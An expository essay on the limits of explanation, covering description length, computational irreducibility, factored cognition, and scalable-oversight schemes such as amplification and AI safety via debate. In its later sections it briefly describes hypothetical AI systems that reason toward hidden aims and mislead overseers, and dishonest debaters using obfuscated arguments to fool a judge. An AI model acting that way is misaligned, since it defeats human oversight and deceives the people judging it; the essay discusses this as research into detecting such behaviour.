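People who cannot explain a pattern may lack a concept, or the pattern may have no short explanation. Mathematicians measure this by an object's *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. The object can be anything a computer can store as a string of 0s and 1s. A string of a million zeros has a short description because one line of code can print it. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them, so they have a short description too. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

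The length of an object's shortest description depends on the programming language, but between any two languages it differs by at most a fixed amount. Adding a translator to the shortest program in one language makes it run in the other, and the translator is the same length for every object.

### Most strings have no short description

There are eight strings of three bits but only seven programs shorter than three bits: the empty program, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each program produces at most one string, so at least one of the eight strings has no program shorter than itself.

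The same count works for longer strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 programs that are more than *k* bits shorter. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than *k* bits shorter than itself. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, fewer than one string in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter, however long the strings are.

This does not tell us how many natural processes lack a short description, because natural processes are not drawn at random from all possible strings. A process can have a useful explanation even when its details have no short description. A casino owner cannot compress the record of a year's roulette spins, but can explain why the wheel makes money.

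### Proving that there is no shorter description

One can prove that a string has a short description by producing one, but it is usually impossible to prove that a string has none, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s. For every *formal system*, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, there is a bound such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's shortest description is longer than the bound.

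Suppose a system proves only true statements, and it contains a proof that the shortest description of some particular string is more than a million bits long. A program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one like this, then print the string that the proof is about. The program would need only the axioms, the instructions for the search and the number one million, which together might take up 10,000 bits. It would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that can't be described in fewer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof.

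Yet by the counting argument, nearly all strings of two million bits have description lengths above a million bits. Mathematicians can be almost certain that a string of two million coin tosses is one of them, but they cannot prove it from those axioms. Adding axioms would raise the bound but not remove it. So someone who has spent years searching for a short explanation can't expect to prove that none exists.

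### Short rules with long consequences

A process can also have a very short description and still be hard to predict. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row. The new colour of each cell depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight results, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the results as a binary number. With 1 for black and 0 for white, this is rule 30:

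| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single black cell, the rule produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The column below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the column does not start repeating in the first billion steps, and that 500,025,038 of those cells are black. A computer has to update about *n*² cells to find the *n*th cell by running the rule. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether the *n*th cell can be found with effort that grows more slowly than *n*.

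Rule 90 does have a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and otherwise white. A single black cell gives two black cells, one place to the left and one to the right. At the next step, the middle cell has two black neighbours and stays white, which leaves two black cells, each two places from the start. Two steps therefore do the same as one step at twice the distance. This holds for any starting row, because the patterns from separate black cells overlap, with black on black making white. Four steps then do the same as one step at four times the distance, and so on. We can therefore predict, without running the rule, that a single black cell will give exactly two black cells after 1,048,576 steps.

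Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if anyone who wants to know its millionth step must go through all million steps or do as much work in another way. He conjectured, from computer experiments, that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that many processes in nature are too. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines the idea formally and proves that nobody can compute the *n*th state of a process that meets the definition faster than by simulating the process. But according to *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023), nobody had yet proved that rule 110, one of the most studied automata, meets the definition.

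A process may have a shortcut that nobody has found. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) also distinguishes this from having no shortcut at all. For example, in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to compute a distant binary digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which mathematicians had assumed until the 1990s was impossible. His method still takes at least as many operations as there are earlier digits.

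Even if rule 30 is irreducible, people can explain some of its behaviour without running it. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. When the columns are next to each other, the proof is short, because the colours of a cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it determine the colour of its left neighbour. Suppose two adjacent columns both repeated every 100 steps from step 1,000 onwards. The column to their left would do the same, and so would every column further left. But the column 2,000 places to the left of the starting cell stays white until step 2,000 and then turns black, so it can't be repeating every 100 steps.

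### What the halting problem rules out

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, H, could do this. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would stop if given its own text. If it would, D runs for ever, and if it wouldn't, D stops. So when D is given its own text, it stops if it doesn't stop and runs for ever if it does. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

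In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. According to *Rice's theorem*, no program can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no general method can determine whether a program ever gives the answer 7, or whether two programs always give the same answers.

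Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't prevent anyone from understanding a particular one. In the Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, no general method can determine whether any given starting pattern will die out. But one small pattern, the *glider*, moves one square diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, it will have moved a million squares after four million steps and will never die out.

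It is much harder to tell whether some other programs will ever stop. For example, a program could search for two cubes of positive whole numbers that add up to another cube, and do the same for every higher power, stopping if it found an example. For centuries, nobody knew whether such a program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, published in 1995, shows that it never will.

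### Simpler rules at a coarser scale

A forecaster can predict rain without knowing the position of every molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether *coarse-graining*, which means ignoring details in a similar way, makes complicated automata simpler.

They divided the row into blocks of, for example, three cells. For every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, they ran the automaton for three steps and recorded what the middle block became. They then replaced each block with a single coloured cell, giving some different blocks the same colour so that some detail was lost. Finally, they checked whether arrangements with the same colours always led to middle blocks of the same colour. If so, the coloured cells followed a rule of their own, and one step of that rule covered three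 steps of the original. If not, they tried another colouring or block size.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one new cell, coloured black only if all three old cells were black. The new cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A solid black region therefore loses one block at each end every three steps of rule 146. If it starts with 100 blocks, none will be left after 150 steps. A person can work this out in their head, although the coarse rule leaves out all the random-looking detail.

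The coarse cells can also correspond to something people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), a longer account of the work, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of spaces and coloured each pair by the number of cars in it. The resulting three-colour automaton shows where traffic is jammed and where it flows.

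They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary automata. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. A search of larger blocks might succeed, but the number of two-colour replacements grows from about 65,000 for blocks of four to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to rule out many replacements at once and searched up to blocks of seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16, and left open whether those rules have any.

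The figure of 240 makes coarse-graining look more useful than it is. Some of the rules were simple to begin with, and some of the coarse versions explain very little. Rule 110 is universal, so questions about its long-term behaviour are as hard as the halting problem, and Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore call it irreducible, in a looser sense than Zwirn's. They coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns every cell white. They could do this because the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If a coarse cell is black only when its block is 01010, all the coarse cells turn white and stay white. This coarse version is correct, but it explains almost nothing about rule 110.

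Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours. Its coarse version has four colours and tracks three kinds of lasting structure. A process's behaviour can therefore be undecidable in detail but easy to predict in some useful respect.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also think they know why coarse rules are so common. For a two-colour automaton, the table of what happens to blocks of four has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits. But a short program can produce the whole table from the eight bits of the original rule. They conjecture that coarse rules are easier to find because the table has such a short description for its size, and that almost every automaton has a coarse rule at a large enough scale. They could not prove this, and some of their numerical evidence concerns only patterns that never reappear, like 01010.

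### Explanations that are too long for a person

None of these limits puts a person at a disadvantage to a stronger reasoner, because they apply to both. The counting argument holds in every language, and no mind that works by computation can solve the halting problem. A mind with more axioms could prove that some strings have longer minimum descriptions, but there would still be a limit to the lengths it could prove. A faster machine would reach the millionth step of an irreducible process sooner, but it would still have to compute every step.

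A stronger reasoner would have an advantage if some explanations are too long for people. The halting problem implies that mathematics has such explanations. Suppose one could use the length of any provable statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof. One could then find out whether a program stops by searching every proof up to the limit for one that shows it stops. A program that stops always has such a proof, because one can list its steps. This search would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such limit can be calculated. Some short statements must therefore have proofs far too long for any person to read, and a machine with more time and memory could go through some of them.

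A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. A single reader couldn't finish an explanation longer than that, but even a much shorter one can be too hard to understand if its parts depend too closely on one another for hierarchical abstraction to help.

Two recent proofs might seem to have no short explanation. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He and Claude, an AI model made by his employer Anthropic, produced 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take 16 years. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*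 (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. A model made by OpenAI wrote a 1,147-page proof that the Yang–Mills equations, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, are mathematically sound. The physicists who assessed it wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

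But these reports came within weeks of the proofs, and shorter proofs may exist. Code in Lean spells out details that mathematicians usually skip. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. New concepts can make an explanation shorter. Kurt Gödel stated in 1936 that moving to a stronger formal system can greatly shorten the proofs of infinitely many theorems. Students who start with better concepts might be able to follow a proof that is too long for today's mathematicians.

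### Does physics create a gap?

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, claims that physics puts some explanations beyond people. Li bases this on *Landauer's principle*, that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase only a limited number of bits each second. Li concludes that the description length of any single step of thought has a limit, *B*. A machine with more power would have a higher limit, so it could understand in one step something a person could only watch or simulate.

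Li calls the limit a postulate, and the argument depends on it. Landauer's principle does not imply the limit, because it concerns how many bits a process erases, not how long a description the process needs. A one-line program can erase a trillion bits by setting them all to zero.

The limit is also far too high to explain why people find anything difficult. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The 2.2 billion words a person might read in 50 years take up about 10¹¹ bits as ordinary computer text. By Li's formula, one second of thought could therefore handle over 60 billion times as much information as a lifetime's reading. People run out of working memory long before they reach this limit. *B* also grows with the time available, so a slower thinker could match a faster one by taking longer over each step.

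Li's own account of language gives people a way around the limit. A mind with a low *B* can divide something complex into parts, understand each part within the limit, and combine them into "arbitrarily complex global structures". Li expects this to fail only if a machine's strategy is irreducible, meaning that no series of steps small enough for people to understand leads to it. Li's main example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, but Li does not show that AlphaGo's strategy is irreducible. Whether an explanation can be divided into steps that people can follow depends on how its parts are connected, which a brain's power supply does not determine.

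## Can people who each read only a small piece understand the whole?

A thousand people may be able to read an explanation that is too long for one person, if each of them takes a part. Companies and scientific fields divide up work in this way, but their members spend years learning about the parts next to their own. *Factored cognition* is a stricter version, in which people solve a large problem through many small, mostly independent tasks, each of which a person can read, understand and finish in a short time. If it works, a group could solve a problem that none of its members has seen as a whole, though it might be hard to say who had understood it.

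### Fifteen minutes each

Ought, a research organisation that set out to test factored cognition, describes how such a group might work in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker receives a question and has 15 minutes. They can answer it directly or send sub-questions to other workers, who can do the same. When the answers come back, the worker combines them and replies.

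For example, someone who has to find 351 × 5,019 might ask one person for 300 × 5,019, which is 1,505,700, and another for 50 × 5,019, which is 250,950. A third person adds these to the remaining 1 × 5,019 and gets 1,761,669. The helpers don't know what their results are for, but the person who asked them can explain why the parts add up to the right answer.

For long documents, a question can contain a *pointer*, a label that stands for a piece of text. A worker can open the pointer or pass it on unopened, so they can hand someone a whole book without reading it. Opening a pointer to a book might show one sentence and another pointer to the rest.

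Suppose a 300-page report concludes that a new bypass will pay for itself within ten years, and someone asks the group whether it contains a mistake that would change this conclusion. The first worker reads the summary, which puts the cost at £80 million and the savings at £9 million a year. She asks one person to check the cost and another to check the savings. The person checking the savings finds that the report assumes 20,000 vehicles a day will each save five minutes, and values an hour at £15. The arithmetic is right, so he asks where the 20,000 comes from and how many of those vehicles would use the bypass. Someone finds on page 112 that surveyors counted 20,000 vehicles a day on the high street. Someone else finds a table on page 240 showing that a third of the drivers there were going to shops in the town, so they would not use a bypass. The savings are therefore about £6 million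 a year, and the bypass would take 13 years to pay for itself.

Nobody read more than a few pages, and nobody read both page 112 and page 240. Yet the first worker can now explain the flaw. She could also say that the conclusion would still hold if only a tenth of the drivers were going to the shops. The group found the flaw only because the person checking the savings asked how many vehicles would use the bypass. If he had asked only where the number came from, the group would have missed it even though every answer was correct.

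### Christiano's conjecture

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general form of the method, which he calls *capability amplification*. A person consults any system that answers questions many times before giving an answer, and the two together should do better than the system alone. In his example, the system can't answer the question of whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. The person asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (two kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

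A developer can then train a new system to give the improved answers directly, let a person consult that system about harder questions, and repeat the process. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes this as a way to train AI systems for work that people can neither do nor judge directly. The method assumes that people can break a large task into smaller ones and do the smallest themselves.

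The idealised version is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Each answer is therefore the one a copy of Hugh would give after consulting further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could hire enough people to do this, since even a tree with ten levels below the first person would need over 11 billion people if each person asked ten questions.

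Christiano conjectures that a large enough group of people could answer questions far beyond any of its members, provided the members are above some threshold of ability. Below that threshold, a group of any size would get stuck. He has asked whether people who could respond only to the billion most common questions might already be above it. If so, a table of their responses, used often enough, could do whatever the group could.

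Ought notes that a group with pointers is universal in Turing's sense, because each worker could carry out one step of a Turing machine. The group could then reach the threshold too easily, by running a program for an artificial mind without anyone knowing what the program did. People in these debates call this acting as "human transistors". Christiano hopes that people can instead divide up the problem itself.

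This requires sub-questions that are simpler than the questions they came from. Christiano suggested imagining a person who picks questions at random, half the time by picking a larger question and then choosing one of its sub-questions. The less likely the person is to pick a question, the more complex it is. "When did it happen?" is simple on this measure because it comes up in investigations of all kinds. If every question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than the original when someone who sees only the sub-question has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. This means the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

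Christiano doubts that this is the right definition, but any definition may have a similar drawback, because leaving out a task's purpose is one of the main ways to make the task short. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* gives an example. Someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of workers suggests getting more views. Another group, which doesn't know that the views are meant to raise revenue, counts each view three times.

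### Knowledge that does not fit into a message

The main argument against factored cognition is that some knowledge can't be conveyed in the workers' written messages, each of which a person must be able to read and act on within minutes. Such knowledge exists only as a trained ability, which people can apply to a whole case but can't take apart or write down. If a problem needs that kind of ability, and no single worker has enough time or sees enough of the problem to use it, adding workers will not help.

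Dividing a translation into small pieces can lose a translator's sense of what sounds natural. To put "He's not getting any younger" into French, a group might have different people translate "he", "not getting" and "any younger", then assemble *il ne devient pas plus jeune*. This is grammatical, but a translator would probably write the more natural *il ne rajeunit pas*. The translator learned this from thousands of sentences and may not know any rule for it. A worker who sees the whole sentence can use the same ability. But the best wording may also depend on the rhythm of the paragraph, or on how a character spoke 200 pages earlier, and no worker sees that much of the text.

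Christiano, who credits the translation example to Wei Dai, would divide such tasks anyway and accept lower quality, even if the group ended up knowing no French and could only recommend a dictionary.

He also described a case in which the loss is certain. Suppose someone's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of bits. The only way to find a sequence's value is for this person to listen to it, at one bit a second, and then give the answer. If copies of this person work for 15 minutes each, each copy can hear at most 900 bits. No number of copies can find the value of a 901-bit sequence, because the values of other sequences reveal nothing about it.

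Trained neural networks present the same difficulty. Computing a single token would take one clerk 63,000 years of multiplication. A group could divide up that work, but its members would only be running the network. They could reason with what the network has learned only if someone turned its weights into statements, and researchers are still working on that.

The argument doesn't rule out that a group could regain a lost ability. Christiano separates knowledge of the world, which a group can relearn from data, from the ability to reason, which it needs from the start. A group that couldn't translate French could collect millions of translated sentences, look for patterns, and perhaps find rules that people can read. But the best translator it could make from the data might be another neural network, which would restore the ability in a form that the group's members still couldn't reason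 with.

### Hypotheses that people cannot take apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) asks how a group could reach an idea that none of its members has time to learn. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines workers who last for one day. They start the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*. This method trains neural networks using the curvature of the error as the weights change, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives that describes that curvature.

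Yudkowsky doubts that any intuitive picture, such as thinking of a second derivative as acceleration, would explain the whole method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He expects the workers could succeed only by running a program they did not understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment. His main concern is safety, because good people cannot ensure that a plan is good if none of them understands it.

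Christiano had already set himself a similar task, getting a good textbook on general relativity from people who have never studied calculus and have one day each. Together they would have to explain the theory, though perhaps none of them could understand it in a day. He said this sounded like a hard problem. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he described their disagreement as being about how far people can divide up cognitive work, and suggested settling it by experiment.

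In the comments, Christiano explained how a group might share a theory. If the theory says that reality meets two conditions, a different person can be responsible for each. He thinks people can share anything they can formalise, including calculus, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster. His view seems right for checking a proof, since each line follows from earlier lines by a rule. It is less convincing for inventing a method, because someone also has to decide which of the endless possible lines are worth writing.

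Christiano also allowed that some hypotheses may be *opaque*, meaning that people can calculate their predictions and see that these are good, but can't break down their internal structure. Such a hypothesis could be dangerous if it contained something that reasoned towards its own aims and predicted well only until a bad prediction would serve them. Christiano proposes judging the hypothesis from outside, by asking whether it is doing anything harmful. He argues that anything trying to mislead people would have to think about how to do it. If a group can break down those thoughts, it can detect them without explaining the rest of the hypothesis.

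This would be much easier than explaining the whole hypothesis, but it depends on a harmful plan being easier to break down than the hypothesis that contains it, which Christiano does not prove. Even if he is right, the group would only have checked that the hypothesis predicts well and contains no harmful plan. It would have learned very little about why the predictions come true.

The time each person gets may matter more than the number of people. One participant in the discussion thought 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could plausibly replace one scientist working for a year. A newcomer might need a day or two to learn what the others had found, leaving several days to add to it. The same participant doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, unless they acted as human transistors.

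### Connections between the pieces

One person spotted the flaw in the bypass report by seeing two short answers side by side. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that people notice a connection between two aspects of a problem only when one person has both in mind. He compares a group whose members each see only part of the problem to a crowd of four-year-olds trying to lift a champion weightlifter's barbell. The children are strong enough together, but they can't all get their hands on it.

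One person can hold more ideas in mind if the group shortens each to a line, as the bypass group did. But whoever shortens an idea has to decide what to keep before anyone knows which other ideas it will connect with. If the person who read page 240 had reported only that most drivers lived nearby, nobody would have found the flaw.

A group can also search for connections by giving each possible combination of ideas to a member. A thousand ideas form 499,500 pairs, which a large company could check, but more than 41 billion groups of four. Some defenders of Christiano's proposal are not worried by such numbers because they expect AI systems to imitate the group. If each member asks two questions, each answered by a new member, a tree with 100 levels has about 10³⁰ members, and each round of iterated amplification could add a level. A group that large could find a good combination by trying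 them all. The member who received the right four ideas might understand the connection, but could pass it on only if it fitted into a message.

People also learn what to ask by answering earlier questions. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem can change her mind thousands of times about which questions matter, while a worker with 15 minutes can do so only a few times. The worker could ask someone else what to ask next, but a good reply would depend on everything the worker had learned so far, and explaining all that might take longer than 15 minutes.

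John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, bases his objection on real companies, which divide problems into pieces all the time. He thinks much of what goes wrong in them happens because nobody deals with how the pieces fit together, even when each department does its own job well. To divide a problem well, a manager has to know how its parts affect one another, and finding this out can be most of the work.

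Organisations design airliners and computer chips that no employee could design alone, so the losses from dividing up work don't always prevent success. But unlike workers who have only 15 minutes each, their employees have years to learn what other departments need, and they usually work on systems that earlier engineers split into parts that interact only weakly.

Ought recognises that a group can fail even when no worker appears to make a mistake. It suggests letting workers examine a record of all the questions and answers. For example, someone calculating an area could check the record to see which unit the person above them needs. But the record may be far too long for one person to read, and Ought warns that studying it in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

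### Experiments with people and with models

In 2018, Christiano thought people could probably learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without each person acting like a transistor in a computer. If they could, he was optimistic that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years. When a reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, he replied that he did not think they had appeared. He saw reasonable progress on easier questions, but it was much slower than he had hoped.

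OpenAI first tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, with a simple program in place of the human. The program showed how to combine small steps, for example by joining two paths into a longer one. The trained systems did about as well as systems that had learned from the correct answers. They could therefore carry out a method that nobody had shown them in full, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could explain what they had learned.

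In Ought's relay programming trials, human programmers took turns working on a puzzle for a few minutes each, with only the notes and code that earlier programmers had left. They solved some of the puzzles. Someone who inherits code this way can run and test it, but may have to work out again why it is written as it is.

A later experiment more closely resembled searching a report for a flaw. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was plausible, without seeing the review or the other steps. Their judgements exposed some of the bad arguments, but people often disagreed about the same step, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. Even if people judged each step correctly nine times in ten, they would accept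 all five steps of a sound argument only 59 per cent of the time.

This experiment shows that a group can sometimes check an argument when each participant checks only one step. It doesn't show that anyone came to understand an argument this way. Participants might never learn what the argument was for, and the researchers could already explain the arguments because they had written them.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one was left. This allowed people to judge most of the model's work without reading the whole book. When people who had read the books rated the final summaries, about five per cent matched the quality of summaries written by humans. Many of the others read like lists of events. A reader of such a summary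 may know what happens in the book but be unable to explain why, because an early summary can omit a clue before anyone knows that it matters. Models can now take in a whole novel at once, so the result matters mainly as a test of the method.

Dividing a task worked much better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues. They had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that Zhang and Norman used, with 20 discs on three pegs. In this version, no disc may go on top of a smaller one, and moving the whole stack to another peg takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Each request covered one move and gave the current position, the previous move and a rule. The rule was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise every other time, and in between to make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disc.

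A model that got one move in 500 wrong would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead. If such a model's errors were independent, a wrong answer would win on about one move in 124 million, so the chance of even one mistake in the whole solution would be under one per cent. The actual solution had no mistakes. But voting removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Christiano likewise notes that showing ten copies of a person the same misleading argument would probably mislead all ten.

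Each request carried out one step of the solution, and the votes checked that step. Neither the requests nor the votes required an explanation of why the solution works. To move 20 discs, one has to move the top 19 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the 19 back on top of it. Someone who knows this can work out that a 21st disc would double the number of moves and add one. The method was already known, and the researchers put it into each request as a rule. The people looking for a flaw in the bypass report had no such rule and had to work out what to ask as they went along.

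## If a person can check a result, do they understand it?

A person can check a million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi without knowing how to solve the puzzle, by playing through the moves and seeing whether any of them breaks a rule. For many other problems too, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Someone who wants to factor 8,051 may have to try primes in order until they reach the 23rd, 83, but they could check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

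*NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that finding the evidence is sometimes far harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this.

A "no" answer is often harder to prove than a "yes." One route is enough to show that a salesman can visit 50 cities in under 1,000 miles, but no single route shows that he can't. The sum of a billion numbers is also hard to check, because the obvious way is to add them up again.

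### Testing a stronger prover

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check enormous sums. In their *sum-check protocol*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power claims a total, and a *verifier* with very little computing power tests the claim by asking the prover questions.

The expression *x* + 2*y* + *xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, has four values, 0, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. A verifier could easily do this sum, but a similar expression with 100 variables would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ values. The protocol avoids adding them. Both sides work *modulo* 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

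1. The prover claims that the total is 7.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, with *x* left as a variable. The prover sends 3*x* + 2. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 2 + 5 = 7, which matches the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 32, so the prover now has to show that the original expression adds up to 32 when *x* is 10.
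4. The prover sends 10 + 12*y*. The verifier tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets 10 + 22 = 32.
5. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 94. The verifier works out the original expression at *x* = 10 and *y* = 7, which is 10 + 14 + 70 = 94, and accepts the claim.

The verifier sets *x* to 10, even though the sum only uses 0 and 1, to catch false claims. Suppose the prover claims a total of 8. The correct formula, 3*x* + 2, would give 7 at step 2, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 4*x* + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and these two meet at *x* = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover has to defend another false number, which at *x* = 10 is 42 instead of 32.

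The prover could then send 10 + 22*y*, which passes the next test because 10 + 32 = 42. But this line meets the correct one only at *y* = 0. At *y* = 7 it gives 164, or 63 modulo 101, and the verifier rejects the claim because the correct value is 94. In each round, the chance of failing to detect a false claim is at most 1 in 101, so the verifier accepts a false claim after both rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Running the two-round check three times, with new random numbers each time, reduces this to less than one in 100,000.

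Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the set of claims that a prover can establish by answering questions from a verifier who has limited time and picks random numbers. *PSPACE* is the set of claims that a computer could settle with limited memory, however long it took. A "limited" amount grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. According to the theorem, the two sets contain the same claims.

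A person with a laptop could exchange messages with a strong enough prover and become almost certain who would win the board game Hex if both sides played perfectly, even on a huge board. But they would learn hardly anything about Hex, because the messages would consist of formulas and random numbers, with no hint of which opening is good or why.

The same is true of the small sum. After the exchange, the verifier is convinced that the total is 7, but can't tell from the exchange how the total would change if 2*y* became 3*y*. Someone who notices that *y* is 1 in two of the four cases can say at once that the total would rise by two.

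### Debate with a human judge

Sum-check works only for claims that someone can turn into a formula. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method for ordinary questions in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give different answers and take turns arguing for them, then a person decides which system gave more true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems debate where a person should go on holiday, and a human judges the debate. The first system recommends Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Because each system looks for the weakest point in the other's case, the judge only has to settle the point that remains in dispute, rather than compare everything about Alaska and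 Bali.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could get the right answer to any question in PSPACE from an ideal debate, while a single system that gave an answer with its evidence could help such a judge only with questions in NP. The proof treats an argument as a game. If one system claims that White can win from a certain position and another denies it, the first plays White's moves, the second plays Black's, and the judge looks only at the final position. If the claim is true, a perfect player will win as White whatever the other side does, so the judge can reach the right verdict from one line of play out of an enormous number.

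In another debate experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two competing systems chose them, one of them arguing for a wrong digit.

The theorem assumes that the judge always answers the last small question correctly and that both debaters play perfectly. The first assumption is doubtful for people, who may prefer the side that sounds better or the answer they already believed. The second can fail when neither debater knows where an argument goes wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano called such arguments *obfuscated* in 2020. For example, a dishonest debater gives an argument with a hundred plausible steps, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't tell the judge which step to reject.

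Most experiments with human judges have used questions about a story that the judges can't read in full. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates didn't help people answer such questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates between people. Their judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after questioning a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, human judges got 88 per cent of the answers right, compared with 60 per cent without help.

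These judges had little reason to prefer one answer to another. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder subject by asking people to judge claims about Covid-19. A debate between two AI systems improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall compared with advice from one. The gain was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream views and 4.7 per cent for sceptics. A judge as reliable as the theorem requires would do equally well whatever their prior beliefs.

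A judge learns more from a debate than a verifier learns from sum-check, because a debate consists of reasons. But these experiments counted only correct verdicts, and a judge who has followed an argument about one paragraph may know which answer is right without knowing how to answer another question about the story.

### A proof that nobody had read

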